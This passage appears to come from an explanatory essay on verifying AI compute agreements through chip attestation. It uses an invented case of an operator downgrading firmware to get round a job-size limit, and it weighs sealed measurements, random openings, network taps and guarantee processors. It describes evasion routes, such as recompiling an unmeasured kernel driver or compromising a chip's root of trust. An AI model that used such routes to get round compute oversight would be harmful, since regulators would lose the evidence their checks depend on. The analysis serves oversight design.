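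If the chips report only properties, all 2.73 million reports contain the words "approved firmware", and all are correct. Taking release 4 off the approved list now would not expose any chips, because the last one stopped running it in June. The regulator has to ask the operator for its installation records, which the operator could have edited beforehand. The vendor may know who downloaded release 4, but not which chips ran it. Employees might talk, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates both whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as simple to set up but of unclear effectiveness, because much depends on how many people were involved and how well they keep quiet or lie. The investigation could take months and still end without an answer.

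If the chips also sealed their measurements, the regulator gives the arbiter the hash of release 4 and the researcher's evidence. The arbiter orders the operator to run a revocation check on every report. The check might take one laptop about ten days, and the arbiter's ruling could easily take longer than that. The regulator ends up with the same 104,100 reports as under full disclosure if the operator kept its opening values or someone else can recover them.

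| | Exact measurements | Properties only | Properties with sealed measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the regulator tell which chips ran release 4, and when? | Yes | Not from the reports | Yes |
| Time needed | Minutes | Months, if it succeeds | Days of computing, plus the arbiter's ruling |
| Whose help it needs | Nobody's | The operator, its staff and the vendor | The arbiter, and the operator or an escrow holder |
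| Earliest likely warning | 4 April | 1 October | 1 October, unless a random opening finds it |
| What the operator reveals | Its whole firmware history, every day | Very little | Which chips ran release 4 |

None of the three shows whether anyone in hall 3 ran a job on more than 500 chips. Investigators need usage logs, power readings or records of network traffic to determine that.

### What sealing restores

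The chips in hall 3 committed to release 4 in April. Neither the operator nor the regulator can change that record in October, even if the operator regrets it or the regulator wants to frame the operator. With property reports alone, the operator could write its account of April after learning what it was accused of.

Each answer also applies to a particular chip on a particular day, so investigators can tell the two halls apart. Hall 6 used release 4 for a month and then moved on, which an arbiter would probably treat as routine. Hall 3 needs more explanation, but the yes-or-no answers don't show why. They show that the hall switched to release 4 on 3 April, and an ordinary upgrade from release 3 would look the same. To learn that the chips were downgraded, the regulator would also need the operator to open a report from 2 April.

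Sealed measurements also help an honest operator. Suppose a newspaper claims that a second company used release 4 to get round the limit. If that company's chips sealed their measurements, it can prove that none of the measurements in its reports match release 4, without revealing which releases it did use. With property reports alone, its only evidence would be its own files. Under full disclosure, it might not have come under suspicion, since the regulator could have checked the claim the same day.

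### What it does not restore

A regulator that sees exact measurements could have noticed hall 3 on 4 April, 180 days before the researcher's discovery. It wouldn't have needed to know that release 4 was faulty. Operators rarely move 1,200 chips to an older release, so a simple daily search for such moves would have found this one. The regulator could then have visited the hall while the chips were still running release 4. With sealed measurements, the reports from 2 April and 4 April differ only in ways that look random. Even with exact measurements, the regulator would detect the move early only if it ran the search.

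Sealing also prevents the regulator from searching the records without a theory of what went wrong. Suppose the researcher had never found the flaw, and the regulator knew only from power readings that hall 3 had run one enormous job in May. If the regulator held the exact measurements, it could compare all 64 records from the chips in hall 3 with those from other halls and list the differences. Because the measurements are sealed, it would have to persuade the arbiter to open every record for a sample of chips in hall 3 and a sample elsewhere, without a specific hash to ask about. If the samples explained nothing, it would have to make a new request. It might need many such requests, and the operator could object to each one.

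Comparisons between companies are harder still. If a regulator oversees five operators and four of them dropped release 4 within a fortnight, the fifth would stand out under full disclosure, but sealed reports from all five look the same. A chip vendor may be better placed to make such comparisons, because it has customers everywhere. Nvidia now requires many foreign cloud companies to use its tracking tool, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A similar tool could let a vendor compare firmware across its customers.

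Part of this loss is deliberate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments could use monitoring features in chips to expand surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, and that companies will worry about trade secrets. It calls for rules on how outsiders may get information and act on it. A regulator free to search everything at any time would not be bound by such rules, so an agreement can't both fully restore free search and protect operators from it.

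### Random openings and standing questions

Random openings of sealed measurements would still have exposed a change as large as the one in hall 3. In May, 12 per cent of the site's chips were on release 4. If the regulator opened 20 random reports that month, it would have a 92 per cent chance of picking at least one from hall 3, and would pick two or three on average. An inspector who saw release 4 in one hall and release 5 everywhere else would probably ask why, several months before October.

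But if the operator had moved only 12 chips, 20 openings would have about a 2 per cent chance of including one of them. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 2,500 openings a month. Full disclosure would reveal 12 moved chips as easily as 1,200.

The openings reveal more than their small number suggests. Twenty reports drawn at random from eight equal halls will, on average, include at least one from seven of them. If each hall runs a single release, the regulator learns the firmware of nearly the whole site every month, although separate commitments would still protect the site's settings. Waiting a month before each opening would reduce the harm from a leak but delay the warning about hall 3.

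The chips could instead include the result of a fixed check in every report. For instance, the root of trust could store the last release it started and report whether the current one is older. That would have flagged all 1,200 chips on their first report after the change, while revealing only that they had moved to an older release. It would also expose harmless downgrades, such as an operator undoing an update that makes jobs crash. And it would find only the problems its designers expected. If hall 3 had stayed on release 4 when everyone else upgraded, each day's report would have shown no downgrade.

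Cankaya proposes a more flexible approach for records of AI workloads, in which old records are screened again with newer software, so a cheat would have to guess what future software will look for. Similarly, a program in a controlled room at the site could read every sealed measurement from the past year and report only how many chips had run a rare release. It could also search for patterns nobody had thought of in April.

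This would recover much of the fleet-wide search at a single site. But the operator would have to load all its measurements and opening values into one machine, and both sides would have to check each new search program for ways to leak more than the agreed result. Cankaya notes that someone who triggers a fault on purpose can leak one bit each time, and recommends agreeing on a maximum number of faults. Comparing five companies would be harder, since rivals would have to put their measurements in the same room or trust a joint computation. These methods can also find an odd pattern without explaining it, so the regulator would still need an ordinary opening afterwards.

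### Limits of exact measurements

Other weaknesses have nothing to do with sealing. A regulator that saw every exact measurement would face them too.

A hash doesn't describe the file it identifies, so the regulator in the example could match a measurement to release 4 on any day of the year and still not know that release 4 disabled the limit. The researcher had to study the firmware itself to discover that. Hashes also don't show whether two files are similar. If the operator ran a copy of release 5 with one altered instruction, the copy's hash would be no more like release 5's than like any other file's.

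Investigators would usually have to ask Nvidia for the firmware image or source code behind one of its hashes. Gu and colleagues found that the company has published the source code of some components, including the kernel driver, the part of the GPU driver that runs inside the operating system. Most of the software behind its confidential computing is closed-source, and users get it only inside the chip or as machine code. Some reference files give measurements generic numbered names, so even a reader with the correct values may not know which component each one covers. An arbiter who suspected that Nvidia was at fault would therefore have to rely on Nvidia to explain the evidence.

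The chip also takes its measurements as the firmware starts. If someone alters the running code an hour later, the measurement is still correct for the startup code but doesn't show the change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a partial remedy that EQTY Lab is working on. Keys in the server's processor and its GPU sign a temporary key and a record of the software loaded at startup. The temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later for training. An operator could seal this longer record in the same way, but it would still miss code that reached the chip by another route.

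The record may omit some of the software. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user described compiling and loading a modified kernel driver on a system with a Hopper GPU. The comparison with Nvidia's reference values still passed. An unnamed respondent explained that the GPU signs measurements of its vBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that Nvidia's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly.

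One forum exchange is weak evidence, but the explanation fits what Gu and colleagues found. Nvidia normally bundles the firmware for the GPU's control processor with each driver release, so the "driver" measurements would identify that firmware, not the driver it came with.

In the invented case, if the 500-chip limit were in the kernel driver, an operator could delete it and recompile the driver. Every report would still contain an approved measurement, and every opening would succeed. The forum user concluded that the server's main processor would have to attest to the kernel driver separately. An oversight agreement could require the server to seal that measurement too, or require the vendor to put the limit in firmware that the GPU measures.

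### When the chip itself is dishonest

Someone who has taken control of the root of trust can make it measure one firmware release and commit to another. The signature will be valid and the opening will match the commitment, so the inspector will wrongly conclude that the chip was running approved firmware. Disclosing exact measurements without a seal would not prevent this, because the chip could report the same false value.

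*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives several reasons to take this possibility seriously. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel TPM with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Security experts interviewed for the paper favoured chips with a separate region used only for security, whereas Nvidia's GPUs use a processor with broader duties. A vendor can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

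Problems can also arise before the operator receives the chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences against tampering from chip design through to manufacturing, finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several layers of defence. Even if two states built a data centre together, they would still have to trust every company in the chips' supply chain, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Open-source processors that both sides could inspect exist, but they are far slower than current AI chips.

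### The case for doing without a shared trusted chip

Cankaya concludes that researchers should largely stop trying to build AI chips that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and failed with anything more complex than a very simple custom chip. A review quoted in the paper found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Under Cankaya's rules, each side therefore distrusts any chip not made domestically, even after inspecting it.

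The alternative is for each side to use its own hardware and check the other's, as the operator does when it checks the output of the verifier's network taps. The two sides share only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

Cross-checking also works when one side has to use a fast chip it doesn't trust. In one of Cankaya's examples, a verifier wants to check a result that the operator claims its AI model produced. The verifier's own small, simple device gives the untrusted chip the inputs but not the claimed result, then compares the chip's output with that result. The chip can't copy a result it was never given, so the easiest way to pass the check is to do the calculation.

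*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* takes a related approach, routing all traffic that leaves the operator's machines through the verifier's equipment, which records commitments to it. The verifier picks outputs at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation predicts them well. The better the prediction, the less of a forbidden job's results could be hidden in the output.

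These designs can deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret even if they are imperfect, because the state would have to evade every check. Cankaya also wants a system that states could install on existing chips within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 per cent.

The drawback is that the verifier has to infer from outside what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that this leaves room for error and evasion, whereas features inside the chip can observe the code and data directly. Cankaya and colleagues tap only the links between the data centre and the outside world, so a forbidden job could still run inside the building as long as its results didn't leave. Their design also needs guards, cameras and inspections to ensure no cable bypasses the taps.

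Network taps also provide different evidence from sealed measurements. They could help show whether hall 3 ran a job on 1,200 chips, whatever firmware was installed, especially if they covered the links between the chips. But the regulator wouldn't learn from them that release 4 made the job possible, or which other sites had the same flaw.

Neither approach helps with chips that the inspectors don't know about. Cankaya posted a version of the paper on the forum LessWrong, titled *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. A reader objected that the two sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips, since a government and its companies could build a secret data centre together. Cankaya agreed that this was an important problem but left it out of the design, calling the solutions more political than technical.

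### The case for better hardware

Supporters of hardware mechanisms also see today's AI chips as too hard to trust, so they propose adding a much smaller device that both sides can examine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that a neutral inspector could check each state's chips and report only whether they complied, but that the major powers are unlikely to agree on an inspector. An open-source processor in a tamper-proof case could take the inspector's place.

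Petrie and Aarne write that such a "guarantee processor" might earn more trust than a GPU. It doesn't have to be fast, so it can be small and simple, and publishing its design wouldn't give away trade secrets. Inspectors could scan randomly chosen units and compare them with the published design. An AI chip could also have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would vote whenever they disagreed.

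In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the verifier doesn't have to trust what happens inside the chip. This is close to Cankaya's position. The two positions still differ on whether two rivals can both come to trust one small device or each needs its own. Using three processors from different suppliers would reduce that difference further, although one supplier might still sabotage its part.

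The hardware approach has advantages over outside monitoring. Checks happen next to the AI chip, so sensitive data doesn't have to leave it. The device could also block a forbidden job, while a network tap can only record evidence of it. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest a commercial incentive, since governments that could reliably see how exported chips were used might have less reason to extend export controls to more countries.

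The main objection is how long deployment would take. Petrie and Aarne estimate that vendors would need one to four years to add the new hardware to all leading AI chips, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still described on-chip metering of computation and hardware off-switches as being at the research and development stage.

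How much weight an opened record deserves depends largely on who might try to defeat the chip's security. Petrie and Aarne think the limited security of existing chips may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. A national regulator investigating hall 3 could therefore give an opened record considerable weight. A rival state would have reason to treat the same record as one clue to compare with power readings, traffic records and its own intelligence.

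A separate device might also make the measurement more trustworthy. Gu and colleagues found that at startup the driver places the firmware for the GPU's control processor in unprotected system memory, and the GPU copies it from there. In principle, a guarantee processor on that path could hash the firmware on its way into the GPU and seal the hash, so the measurement would not rely on the GPU. The guarantee processor would still have no independent measurement of the vBIOS, which the GPU loads from its own flash memory.
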